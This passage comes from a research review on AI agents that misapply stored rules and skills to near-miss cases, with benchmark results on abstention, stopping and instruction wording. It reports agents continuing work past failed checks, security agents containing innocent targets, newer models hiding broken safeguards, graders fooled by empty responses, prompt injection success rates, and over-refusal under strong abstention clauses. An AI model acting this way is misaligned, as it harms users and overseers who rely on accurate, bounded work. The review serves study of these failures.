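- Avoidance rules: don't add a variance note without a threshold.
- Recovery notes: if the draft contains an unneeded note, delete it.

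An extraction program writes a skill's goal, procedure and tools from a successful run. If a similar failed run exists, the program uses it to write the risk cues, avoidance rules and recovery notes. A check then discards any skill without risk cues or avoidance rules, so every stored skill has some stated limit, but the recorded runs may not support that limit. If there is no similar failed run, the model has to come up with a risk itself, much as the model in *Phantom Guardrails* came up with rules that its game didn't have.

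When the agent searches its store, the software always includes the procedure but adds the boundary fields only if they overlap enough with the current situation. This saves space, but it could hide the limits when the agent most needs them, because a near miss may share few words with the written limit. Finally, a checker compares the agent's proposed tool call with the retrieved fields and can block or revise the call. The call must satisfy every matching skill, so one badly written avoidance rule could stop a correct action.

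Padding the skills with more procedure lowered the margin from 10.71 to 5.14, about two-thirds of the drop to 2.26 seen with the boundary fields. A longer prompt apparently weakens the influence of any one procedure. The content of the boundary fields might explain the remaining third.

The researchers also examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The model gave each token of the boundary fields 0.15 times as much weight as a token of the procedure when the skill fitted the task, 1.23 times as much when it didn't, and 1.81 times as much after a failed step. In the small model Qwen3-8B, blocking attention to the boundary fields raised the margin by 3.45, while blocking attention to the procedure or to random text of the same length had no such effect, so the model did use the stated limits.

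Lin and colleagues say that this undid 69.4% of the difference between plain and boundary-aware skills. That figure seems inconsistent with the published margins, since a rise of 3.45 is about 41% of the difference between 10.71 and 2.26. They may have calculated it on another set of cases. In Qwen3-14B, the same intervention raised the margin by only 0.27. Blocking the fields therefore multiplied the odds of the wrong tool over the alternative by about 30 in the smaller model and 1.3 in the larger one. The researchers suggest that the larger model gets the same information in other ways. It may also rely less on the boundary fields.

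### What the boundary fields gained

Lin and colleagues then tested complete agents on 800 multi-turn function-calling tasks from BFCL and 168 tasks in simulated apps from AppWorld. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model and test | No memory | Plain skills | Skills with conditions only | Skills with all boundary fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, BFCL | 34.1 | 33.9 | 35.3 | 38.9 |
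| Qwen3-14B, BFCL | 39.9 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, BFCL | 43.5 | 46.8 | 46.4 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, BFCL | 52.0 | 53.4 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, AppWorld | 29.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, AppWorld | 33.3 | 46.4 | 53.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, AppWorld | 62.5 | 66.1 | 60.1 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, AppWorld | 35.1 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 54.8 |

The full set of fields did best in every row, but some gains are smaller than they appear in the paper's summary. The headline improvement of 23.8 points on AppWorld is relative to Qwen3-14B with no memory. The improvement over plain skills was 10.7 points for that model and 1.8 for the largest. On BFCL, adding boundary fields to plain skills helped the two larger models solve one and three more tasks out of 800.

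Plain skills lowered the BFCL scores of the two smaller models, as one would expect if agents copy procedures that don't fit. The results for the larger models were mixed. In one part of BFCL, a function needed for the task is missing, and the agent should not call a similar one instead. Plain skills helped both larger models there, raising the score of Qwen3.5-397B from 50.0% to 53.0%. On requests that lack necessary information, which make up another part, plain skills lowered the same model's score from 44.5% to 40.0%, and boundary fields brought it back to 44.0%.

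Besides the boundary fields, the full system adds a repair step, which gives the agent a hint from the recovery notes when an action fails. With the boundary fields in the prompt but no repair step, Qwen3-8B solved 29.2% of AppWorld tasks, slightly fewer than with no memory, though it kept nearly all of its gain on BFCL. So this model's improvement on AppWorld depended on recovering from mistakes as well as avoiding them.

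Another test measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent reads. Attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B 8.0% of the time without memory, 10.0% with plain skills and 5.9% with boundary fields. But the model also completed fewer of its legitimate tasks with boundary fields (35.9%) than without memory (41.0%), so some of its apparent caution may have been a general failure to complete tasks. For Qwen3-14B, boundary fields improved both attack resistance and task completion.

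Lin and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning mode to keep the comparison clean. This removed a step in which a model could check a rule's condition before naming a tool, so the results may overstate the problem for agents that reason first.

### How memories mislead coding agents

Kim and colleagues examined the opposite of a benefit, which they call negative transfer: tasks that an agent solved without memory and failed with it. Their evidence is direct, since the model wrote the memories from its own runs. They sort the failures into three categories:

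- Domain-mismatched anchoring: a memory looks similar on the surface but comes from a problem with a different structure, and the agent adopts its assumptions.
- Misapplied best-practice transfer: the agent repeats a procedure that worked before, although the new task has different requirements.
- False validation confidence: a memory about checking one's work leads the agent to rely on superficial tests of its own and miss part of the specification.

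Anchoring and misapplied practices are close to over-triggering. In one example, an agent used a routine for writing R files in a C++ environment. False confidence is different because the advice to check one's work does apply to the task, but the agent checks badly. A more precise condition for when to use that memory wouldn't have prevented the failure. The categories describe how memories mislead agents but don't measure how often this happens. Overall success rates don't measure it either, because new successes can offset the failures.

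Giving GPT-5-mini a memory of short, general insights from other benchmarks raised the average share of tasks it solved within three attempts from 52.3% to 56.0%. Raw records of commands gave a smaller average gain and lowered the score on one set of terminal tasks from 31.5% to 27.0%.

Kim and colleagues compared the insights that revealed least about the original task with those that revealed most, and the more general ones even did slightly better, 53.4% to 52.3%. This is compatible with the evidence that broad notes cause harm, because advice like "write a small test for each fix" applies so widely that there are few near misses on which to misapply it. A rule about variance notes applies narrowly, and making it more general would produce mistakes. Whether generality helps therefore depends on how widely the lesson really applies, which an average over many lessons doesn't show.

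### When the rule states its own condition

Writing down when a rule applies did not reliably raise scores in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Their version with applicability conditions only has the form "if C, do A", so it is a fairly direct test of whether agents over-trigger because their memories describe an action without its limits. If they do, adding the condition should fix most of the problem. Compared with plain skills, this version raised BFCL scores by 1.4 and 3.6 points for the two smaller models and lowered them by 0.4 and 1.8 points for the two larger ones. On AppWorld, it helped one model, hurt another and made no difference to the other two.

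The complete set of fields did better, perhaps because it covers what to avoid as well as when to act. The evidence for this explanation is thin. Lin and colleagues compared boundary fields with an equal amount of extra procedure on BFCL, and each version did better on about half of the tasks where their results differed. On AppWorld, boundary fields did slightly better. But these scores are for whole tasks, and most tasks may not contain a near miss, so a real improvement in restraint could be too small to show up in the total.

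Other studies seem more hopeful, but their results may not apply to an agent doing the April reconciliation. In Qiu and colleagues' airline task and others like it, programs rarely misapplied a rule when the agent's notes had identified the right group or a broader one. In those tasks, the model turns its rule into code before any test cases arrive. The code then compares each airline with a list, so an airline's resemblance to a listed one has no effect. The agent doing the reconciliation has to make the comparison itself, in the middle of other work.

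Some tests, including SkillCoach's abstention experiment, also make the decision easier by asking the agent whether a rule applies. An agent working in April has to raise that question about the variance-note rule itself, while trying to finish a reconciliation. This may be partly why narrow wording did so little to protect agents in *The Memory Trap*.

In TriggerBench, GPT-5.2 often gave unnecessary reminders even when the prompt stated both the original reason to speak and the reason to stay silent, as in the example of the cello in the taxi. This is a problem for the idea that models over-trigger because a missing condition leaves no words in the prompt. In these cases, the model may instead connect the arrival with the cello without checking what happened in between. Adding "unless someone has already reminded him" to the rule would tell the model what to check for, but wouldn't ensure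 that it checks.

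## Whether larger and newer models hold back better

If an agent adds a variance note in April because it didn't check for a threshold, an obvious remedy is to use a better model. "Better" can mean several things, though, and discussions of "scale" often run four of them together:

- Parameter count is the number of adjustable values in a model's network. Qwen3-14B has about 14 billion, and Qwen3-0.6B about 0.6 billion.
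- Model generation is a model's place in a series of releases. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, came after Opus 4.7.
- Reasoning effort is how much a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Users can often change this without changing the model.
- General capability is how well a model does across many kinds of task, whatever the reason.

A new release may have more parameters, better training and longer reasoning all at once, so a comparison of two companies' best models can't show which of these mattered. (In SkillCoach, Zhu and colleagues use "scale" for something else again, the number of skills in an agent's library.)

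### Recognizing a case without checking its condition

A better model can find more of the cases where a rule applies and still misapply the rule more often. Suppose the agent recognizes a job as the kind of job the rule is about with probability r. This probability is the same for positive cases and near misses, because they look alike. Once it has recognized the job, it checks the condition with probability c, always correctly. If it doesn't check, it applies the rule. Then

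recall = r

false positive rate = r(1 − c)

J = rc

With r = 0.5 and c = 0.4, the agent adds the note to 50% of reconciliations with a threshold and 30% of those without one. A better model with r = 0.9 and the same c adds it to 90% and 54%. The better model scores higher on J (0.36 versus 0.20) even though it adds nearly twice as many unwanted notes. To keep the false positive rate at 30%, it would have to check the condition two-thirds of the time.

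Dividing the false positive rate by recall gives 1 − c, the share of recognized near misses that the agent didn't check. Qiu and colleagues' results are direct evidence and allow a rough estimate of this share. When the stronger GPT-6-Sol replaced GPT-6-Luna, the ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.07 with ACE and from 0.90 to 0.25 with the raw practice history. With GEPA, it went from 0.67 to 0.71, so Sol apparently checked no more carefully than Luna. Luna's ratios are imprecise because its rates were low. The formula also doesn't fit EvoSkill or ReasoningBank, where Sol applied rules to near misses more often than to positive cases.

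### Parameter count within one family

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of model size on near misses when models of one family extract rules from agent trajectories. The comparison of Luna and Sol comes closest, but those two may differ in training as well as size. In Lin and colleagues' BFCL tests, plain skills lowered the scores of the 8B and 14B Qwen3 models but raised the 32B model's score. These results don't show whether the 32B model was harder to mislead or made better use of the skills that fit.

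*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models of different sizes within a family on cases much like near misses. Each prompt contains a statement of a false theory, several examples worked out with it, and a question about the real world. To give an invented example, a prompt might present one man's theory that objects fall faster in proportion to their weight, list the fall times it predicts for three objects, and ask how long a fourth really takes. The wording suggests that the theory is personal or unsupported, without stating that it is false. The score, called the Reality Rate, is the share of answers that match the facts among those that match either the facts or the theory. This evidence is only partly direct because, although the model can work out the rule from the examples, the prompt also states it and includes no record of an agent's work.

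Accuracy on a separate test of learning valid rules from examples rose from 45% for Qwen3-0.6B to 72% for Qwen3-14B, while the Reality Rate fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. Li and colleagues call this inverse scaling, but the fall is small and may be partly due to chance. The 3,500 cases are five variants of each of 700 theories, so the margin of error on the difference is roughly 2 to 5 points, depending on how similarly a model treats the variants.

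Better extraction alone could also explain the fall. A small model that can't work out the false rule can't give the answer that follows from it, so the Reality Rate can drop as r rises even if c stays the same. Either way, the larger model was much better at learning rules but no better at rejecting false ones.

All of these Qwen3 models were base models, which haven't had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Such models are good at continuing a series of examples in the same pattern. Li and colleagues found that removing the examples raised the Reality Rate by 30 points on average, compared with 8 points for removing the statement of the theory.

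Among six recent models also tested, all from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest Reality Rate, at 55%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash the lowest, at 14%. The other four scored between 37% and 45%, well above Qwen3-14B. These scores are still poor, but they are evidence against a general law that stronger models reject inapplicable rules less often.

In a different setting, size clearly helped. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) compares models that learned different numbers of rules in training. At the same size, models that learned 6,400 rules generally produced more false positives on individual facts than those that learned 16 or 256. Larger models could combine few false positives with near-perfect accuracy on new facts they had to infer over a wider range of training mixtures than smaller models could. This evidence is indirect, because the rules are part of the model itself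 and the errors concern facts, not cases outside a rule's scope.

### A curve that rises, falls and rises again

Comparing only two model sizes can be misleading. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models as graders, which is a different task from applying an extracted rule. The grader sees a question, a reference answer and a response, and decides whether the response reaches the reference answer. They submitted responses with no content, such as a colon or the word "Solution", so every "yes" was a false positive.

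The false positive rate did not rise or fall steadily with size in Qwen2.5 models, which were tested at seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model had the lowest rate. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, was low again at 7 and 14 billion, and climbed at 32 and 72 billion. Comparing only two sizes can therefore mislead, since the rate was lower at 14 billion than at 3 billion but higher again at 72 billion.

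The smallest model's low rate wasn't a sign of restraint, since its agreement with human graders on ordinary responses was close to chance (a kappa of 0.10). The 72B model agreed with human graders more than the 7B model did (0.88 against 0.80), but it accepted 67% of the empty responses, while the 7B model accepted 13%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, the 72B model's false positive rate on grade-school math fell from 88% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions it fell only from 62% to 50%, so this probably explains only part of the problem.

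The curve may also be specific to Qwen2.5, since Llama 3 accepted 77% of the empty responses at 8 billion parameters and 81% at 70 billion. An empty response is more like a far negative than a near miss, so the curve may not hold for a job like the April reconciliation.

### Newer releases

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang and colleagues found that newer Claude models were mostly less affected by their own notes than older ones, though Sonnet 5 hid broken safeguards slightly more often than Sonnet 4.6. The study didn't measure recall, so it can't show whether the newer models also made less use of notes that did apply.

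*Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a narrower comparison, in which the agent has to open the supplied skills before it can follow them. Each of the 177 tasks has a suitable skill, so the test has no near misses. But it includes tempting shortcuts that the skill forbids, and a "boundary" score measures how well the agent avoids them.

Opus 4.8 did about as well as Opus 4.7, though two releases are too few to establish a trend. In Claude Code, agents opened the right skill on 97% of tasks with Opus 4.7 and 94% with Opus 4.8, and the boundary score went from 0.71 to 0.70. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share of tasks rose from 84% to 88% and the boundary score from 0.71 to 0.72.

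The differences between companies' models are larger, but mostly in how often they recognize the right skill. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 opened the right skill on 97% of tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 32%. After opening it, they had boundary scores of 0.72 and 0.70. A model can evidently be much better at recognizing that a skill is relevant without being much better at following the limits written in it.

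Recognition also depends on the software around the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the right skill about twice as often in Codex, on 65% of tasks. By contrast, *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* concludes that the model matters far more than the software. It reports that in Codex, GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none. The results may differ because Han and colleagues made sure that each task had a skill with requirements the agent couldn't guess, whereas an auditing agent could reasonably start work without opening a skill.

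In *AgentAbstain* (2026), an indirect test built from matched pairs of tasks, no agent got both tasks right in more than 60% of pairs, whatever its size or release date. This result also gives little support to the idea that newer models have solved the problem.

### Reasoning effort

More reasoning can help a model check a condition, but it can also lead the model to find further reasons to act. The clearest comparison comes from TriggerBench, an indirect test in which high reasoning effort helped GPT-5.2 give due reminders but hardly helped it stay silent.

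Zhao and colleagues found mixed effects when they asked their grader models to reason step by step and took the majority verdict from five sampled answers. This lowered the 72B Qwen2.5 model's average false positive rate from 67% to 51% but raised the 7B model's from 13% to 40%. On grade-school math, the 7B model went from accepting 13% of the empty responses to 88%. Both Llama models improved overall, although the larger one got worse on grade-school math. The experiment changed the reasoning and the voting together, so their effects can't be separated, and these 2024 models lacked the built-in reasoning mode that current models use.

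### General capability

The best evidence that capability helps comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ICLWorld*. Their agents watch a video of someone doing a computer task under an unusual rule, such as writing a notification in a particular letter case. The video never states the rule, so the agent has to infer it. On 13 tasks, the researchers tested each agent both in the situation from the video and on a fresh instance of the same task:

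| Model | Solved in the same situation | Solved on a new instance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 13 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 11 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 11 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 9 of 13 | 2 of 13 |

The four weaker models seem to have copied many of the actions in the video. Kimi K3, for example, solved 11 tasks in the original situation after watching the video but only 7 after reading the same rules. The two strongest models mostly kept what they had learned when the details changed.

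This is direct evidence about extraction but not about restraint. The rule still applies to the new instance, so an agent that fails has either missed the rule or carried it out badly. An agent could pass every test and still use the same letter case in messages where nobody wanted it.

Another part of ICLWorld comes closer. Each task has three versions of its rule, which call for different behavior in the same situation, so an agent that acts out of habit can get at most one right. This differs from a matched pair, where the rule stays the same and the case changes. On 37 computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 49%, 49% and 76% under the three versions, and solved 38% under all three. Astra rarely failed because it didn't know the rule. It identified the rule 97% of the time in a multiple-choice question before it began, but completed only 58% of the runs. Liu and colleagues ran every model at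 high reasoning effort, and nearly all of them in software from the model's own developer, so the gap between strong and weak agents could have several causes.

Zhu and colleagues likewise report that stronger models could handle more distracting skills before their choices got worse, and kept better to the skills' limits. But the ranking of models changes with the kind of limit. *FORTIS* (2026), which also supplies the skills, measures how often agents choose a skill or tool with broader powers than a task requires. Opus 4.7 was best at choosing a skill, though it still failed more than a third of the time. When the skill was fixed and the agent had to choose a tool within that skill's limits, Qwen3.6-Max had the lowest failure rate of the ten models, at 45%, and GPT-5.4 the highest, at 67%. But the same Qwen model had the lowest overall score in Han and colleagues' Codex tests.

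Highly capable models can also act far too readily. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) had four models respond to simulated cyberattacks. Each model reads logs, alerts and emails, some of which contain instructions planted by the attacker, and can isolate a computer, block a domain or reset a user's account. The evidence is indirect because the models haven't extracted any rule and only judge when to act and against whom.

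| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Correct targets contained | Wrong actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 97% | 1.23 |
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 1.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 72% | 85% | 1.15 |

Barnes calls the figures in the third column false positive rates, but they were not measured on negative cases. Every episode contains an attack, so some containment is right. The models erred by also acting against innocent targets. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it listed every containment tool with examples of how to use it.

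Sonnet 4.5, which Barnes describes as partially calibrated, waited about three steps longer than the others before acting. But most of its advantage came from the six of 40 episodes in which it contained nothing. In the 34 episodes where it acted, it made at least one wrong containment in about 29 (85%). It averaged 1.35 wrong actions per episode in which it acted, more than GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek. Holding back also made it miss some correct targets, so it looks more like a generally cautious agent than one much better at telling targets apart.

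With only 40 episodes per model, the gap between Sonnet's 72% and DeepSeek's 90% could be partly due to chance. All four models predate February 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The four also come from different companies, so we can't tell from these results whether size, generation or training made Sonnet more cautious.

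## What instructions and prompts change

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. Suppose an agent keeps adding unwanted variance notes to jobs like the April reconciliation, and the developer writes "leave the note out unless you are sure it is needed". The agent will probably add fewer unwanted notes, but it may also leave out some that the user wants, because the instruction doesn't include a way to recognize jobs that need one. Telling the agent to look for a threshold in the request before adding a note gives it a way to recognize those jobs, so this could prevent unwanted notes without losing the right ones.

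A general warning mainly changes how willing the agent is to act, while pointing to the condition can improve its ability to tell positive cases from near misses. Both can lower the false positive rate, so a developer also has to check recall to know which change occurred.

### Willingness and discrimination

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, gives each of these its own measure. It assumes that every job gives the agent some amount of evidence that the rule applies. Positive cases give more evidence than near misses on average, but the two groups overlap. The agent applies the rule whenever the evidence passes a cutoff. A warning raises the cutoff, which lowers recall and the false positive rate together. Better discrimination moves the two groups apart. If the evidence in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, then

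d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

c = ½ [z(recall) + z(false positive rate)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discrimination, d′, is 0 for an agent that can't tell the groups apart. Leaning, c, is positive for an agent that tends to act and negative for one that tends to hold back.

The agent in the earlier scoring example had a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 40% on near misses. These invented results show what different instructions might do to it:

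| Instructions | Recall | False positive rate | d′ | c | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| With a warning | 83% | 17% | 1.90 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| With a stronger warning | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | −0.70 | 0.55 |
| With a pointer to the condition | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

The warning raises J without making the agent better at telling the cases apart, so a higher J, or a higher share of correct pairs, does not prove better discrimination. The same warning helps an agent that acts too readily but makes a balanced agent worse.

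### Asking an agent to hold back

*AgentAbstain* tests this with 263 matched pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The evidence is indirect because the agent doesn't extract a rule and only decides whether to carry out a task. In each pair, the agent should complete one task (the act task) and refuse or ask a question on the other (the abstain task). The two tasks differ by a single change to the request, the tools or the data. In one abstain task, a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a law, but the official registry lists the approved version as 2025.

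Some problems are visible from the start, such as a missing detail, contradictory constraints or a missing tool. Others appear only during the work, when a tool fails or two sources conflict. If the task involves changing something, a program checks whether the agent made the change, and a language model judges whether the reply declined the task or asked a question. The agent counts as abstaining only if it passes both checks. It fails if it cancels a flight and then says it couldn't proceed, or if it stops without telling the user why.

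The table ranks the 17 models by the share of pairs in which they got both tasks right.

| Model | Both tasks right | Abstain tasks right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 65.2% | 2.06 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 79.0% | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.0% | 66.3% | 1.63 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 61.2% | 1.78 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 49.5% | 70.1% | 1.39 | 0.04 |
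| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.4% | 65.5% | 1.46 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 68.0% | 1.37 | 0.13 |
| GLM-5 | 48.0% | 62.1% | 1.44 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46.4% | 59.8% | 1.33 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.7% | 63.3% | 1.20 | 0.12 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.8% | 50.1% | 1.28 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.6% | 52.5% | 1.27 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% | 44.0% | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.1% | 60.6% | 1.21 | 0.19 |
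| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 43.0% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.5% | 52.1% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 33.3% | 44.8% | 0.99 | 0.54 |

The top two models are practically tied but behave differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at telling the tasks apart and leans toward acting, so it got about 90% of the act tasks right but only 65% of the abstain tasks. Opus 4.7 leans very little either way and got 76% of the act tasks and 79% of the abstain tasks right. Differences in willingness to act can't explain the whole ranking, because the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest d′, which measures how well a model tells the tasks apart, don't overlap. They do seem to explain the difference between DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, since d′ barely changed while c, which measures leaning, rose from 0.49 to 0.76.

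The models' ranking also depends on the software and the scoring. When the researchers ran Kimi K2.5 in different software, its share of correct pairs rose from 33.5% to 45.4%. Kimi also stopped without explanation on 38% of the abstain tasks. If those stops counted as successes, it would get 57.6% of pairs right.

The researchers then added one of two clauses to the instructions for both tasks in every pair. The mild clause allowed the agent to ask a question or decline if it couldn't complete the request correctly or an important detail was unclear. The strong clause required the agent to verify, before acting, that the request was unambiguous, consistent and possible with the available tools, and that no tool result contradicted the request. If any check failed, the agent had to refuse or ask.

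| Model | Clause | Act tasks right | Abstain tasks right | Both right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Mild | 86.8% | 65.5% | 55.6% | 1.72 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strong | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% | 1.90 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mild | 80.5% | 58.4% | 47.8% | 1.35 | 0.38 |
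| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strong | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mild | 65.9% | 87.7% | 55.5% | 1.79 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strong | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% | 1.77 | −0.65 |

Success on act tasks corresponds to recall. Failure on abstain tasks is close to a false positive rate, except that it includes the silent stops. (The d′ and c values don't follow exactly from these columns, because the researchers calculated them from the language model's verdicts alone.)

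The mild clause shifted DeepSeek's criterion c and raised its share of correct pairs by 11 points, but hardly changed d′. The strong clause produced about the same c as the mild one but raised d′ to 1.80, and DeepSeek got as many act tasks right as it had without a clause. Opus was balanced without a clause, and both clauses only shifted it toward holding back. With the strong clause, Opus declined or asked on 41% of the act tasks, up from 19%.

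A list of checks could plausibly improve discrimination. On abstain tasks where the problem appeared during the work, 74% of failures happened after the agent had seen the problem in a tool result, and the strong clause tells the agent to compare those results with the request. But the researchers wrote that clause knowing which problems the benchmark contains, and a developer wouldn't have a list that matched so well. Each model did every task only once per clause, and the confidence intervals for d′ extend about a quarter of a point either way, so Gemini's rise from 1.49 to 1.72 with the mild clause may be chance.

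### Permission to stop

An agent may notice that it should stop but continue because it thinks the user wants a finished result. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 97 industrial quality-control tasks. DMAIC stands for Define, Measure, Analyze, Improve and Control, the stages of a common method for improving a manufacturing process. At each stage, the result of one analysis determines whether the next is valid. The evidence is indirect because the conditions for validity come from published standards and project reports, not from the agent's own past work.

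In one task, inspectors at an electronics factory judge circuit boards by eye. If their judgments still don't match the answer key well enough after the factory rewrites its criteria, the project should end, because the reject counts can't be trusted. GPT-6 Astra calculated the agreement correctly and wrote that the new criteria had not produced a reliable measurement, but it then requested the reject counts and ran four more analyses on them. With different data, the inspectors match the answer key well enough after the rewrite, and running the same analyses is correct.

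At decision points tested with both kinds of data, the 13 models correctly continued 92% of the time but correctly stopped or changed course only 19% of the time. This scoring is strict because it counts any calculation past a failed check as an error, even when a model planned to label the extra results as non-certifying, as Astra did. Quality-control experts who read a sample of reports from 11 of the models estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where the agent should have stopped or changed course.

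Peng and colleagues then added an instruction that a justified stop counts as completing the task and that invalid work earns no credit. The table shows the effect on four models, with changes of course counted as stops.

| Model | Correct stops before | Correct stops after | Correct continuations before | Correct continuations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% | 79% | 82% | 67% |
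| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 25% | 78% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% | 23% | 79% | 77% |

With permission, Astra made fewer correct continuations and more correct stops, but it also got better at telling when to continue. Before the change, it continued at 82% of the points where it should have and 77% of those where it shouldn't, a d′ of about 0.2. Afterwards, it continued at 67% and 21%, a d′ of about 1.2. If permission had only made Astra readier to stop, cutting wrong continuations to 21% would have left it continuing at only about a quarter of the points where it should have. These values are rough because some of the failed continuations were wrong turns, not stops, and the continuation figures include decision points that the researchers tested with only one kind of data.

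The instruction seems to have made Astra act more often on results it had already calculated. It didn't teach Astra how to check a measurement. Not acting on calculated results can't explain DeepSeek's failures, since the same instruction left its correct stops at 23%. Twelve of the 13 models still stopped correctly less than half the time.

A preregistered follow-up compared different wordings on 32 of the tasks, using only Astra and DeepSeek. Without permission, Astra was right with both kinds of data at an average of 2.3 out of 16 decision points. Permission raised that average to 10.0, and a paraphrase worked about as well. DeepSeek averaged fewer than two with permission and fewer than five with the paraphrase.

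Another version stated the rules about prerequisites without mentioning whether stopping counts as completion. With this version, DeepSeek's correct stops rose by 25 points to 44% (the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 11 to 42 points), and its correct continuations stayed about the same. Astra's correct continuations fell by 42 points under the same rules, and its 12-point gain in correct stops could be due to chance. Adding reminders during the work brought DeepSeek another 5 points, which could also be due to chance.

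DeepSeek may therefore have needed the rules, while Astra mainly needed to be told that it was allowed to stop. This fits the results but doesn't explain why the rules made Astra so cautious. Developers need to retest an instruction that works well for one model, with both kinds of case, before using it with another.

Explaining what follows from a failed check may also help models stop when they should. In a small extension to genetics, three OpenAI models made 20 of 24 correct stops with instructions that explained the consequences and 17 with instructions that gave only the numerical limits. The overall drop came entirely from the genetic association studies, where correct stops on whether differences in ancestry could distort the result fell from four of six to none.

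### Wording the rule's limits

The wording of a rule can affect discrimination before the agent starts work. In *SkillSeam*, Kang (2026) introduced six defects one after another into a well-organized collection of skills, running 32 tasks at each stage. The evidence is indirect because the skills were already written.

In the fifth stage, Kang replaced yes-or-no triggers with bland descriptions. For the variance note, this would mean replacing "does the reconciliation have a threshold?" with something like "helps with variances". Routing conflicts, in which skills compete for the same task, rose from 3 of 32 tasks to 30. The agent also loaded 3.7 times as much skill text. Its accuracy fell by just 3 points, so a developer who tracked only finished tasks would have missed most of the problem.

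An agent might consider two skills and still use the right one, so these conflicts aren't false positives on near misses. The collection already contained the four earlier defects, including a duplicate skill and two skills with overlapping functions, so bland descriptions might do less harm in a collection without duplicates.

One way to sharpen a skill's description is to add what the skill is not for. When Kang added such labels to a disorganized collection of 16 skills, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 85.7%. Kang attributes the drop to the labels describing a boundary without making the triggering condition easier to observe. "Not for ordinary reconciliations" doesn't help an agent that can't tell which reconciliations are ordinary. However, the experiment had only about 100 sessions per version, so the drop could easily be chance and is weak evidence against such labels. Lin and colleagues'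 boundary fields, which also include what to avoid, did somewhat better than plain skills.

Concrete cases may convey a rule's boundary better than a label does. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) found that adding examples and counterexamples to written rules improved detection and reduced false alarms for most models.

In all of these tests, someone else supplied the rule or the skill. There is less direct evidence on prompts, and TRACE adds little because it doesn't isolate the prompt's effect. The clearest direct result comes from Qiu and colleagues' experiment with hidden rules such as the one about airlines. Explaining to GPT-6-Luna what kind of group the labels stood for raised recall and added hardly any false positives, so d′ rose from about 0.2 to 1.5. The improvement came from better rules, and the explanation didn't ask for caution.

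### Pressure to use a skill

Developers also have the opposite problem, where an agent ignores a skill it needs. They might respond by telling the agent "you must use the available skills". If this only makes the agent more willing to open any skill, the agent will probably open more irrelevant ones too.

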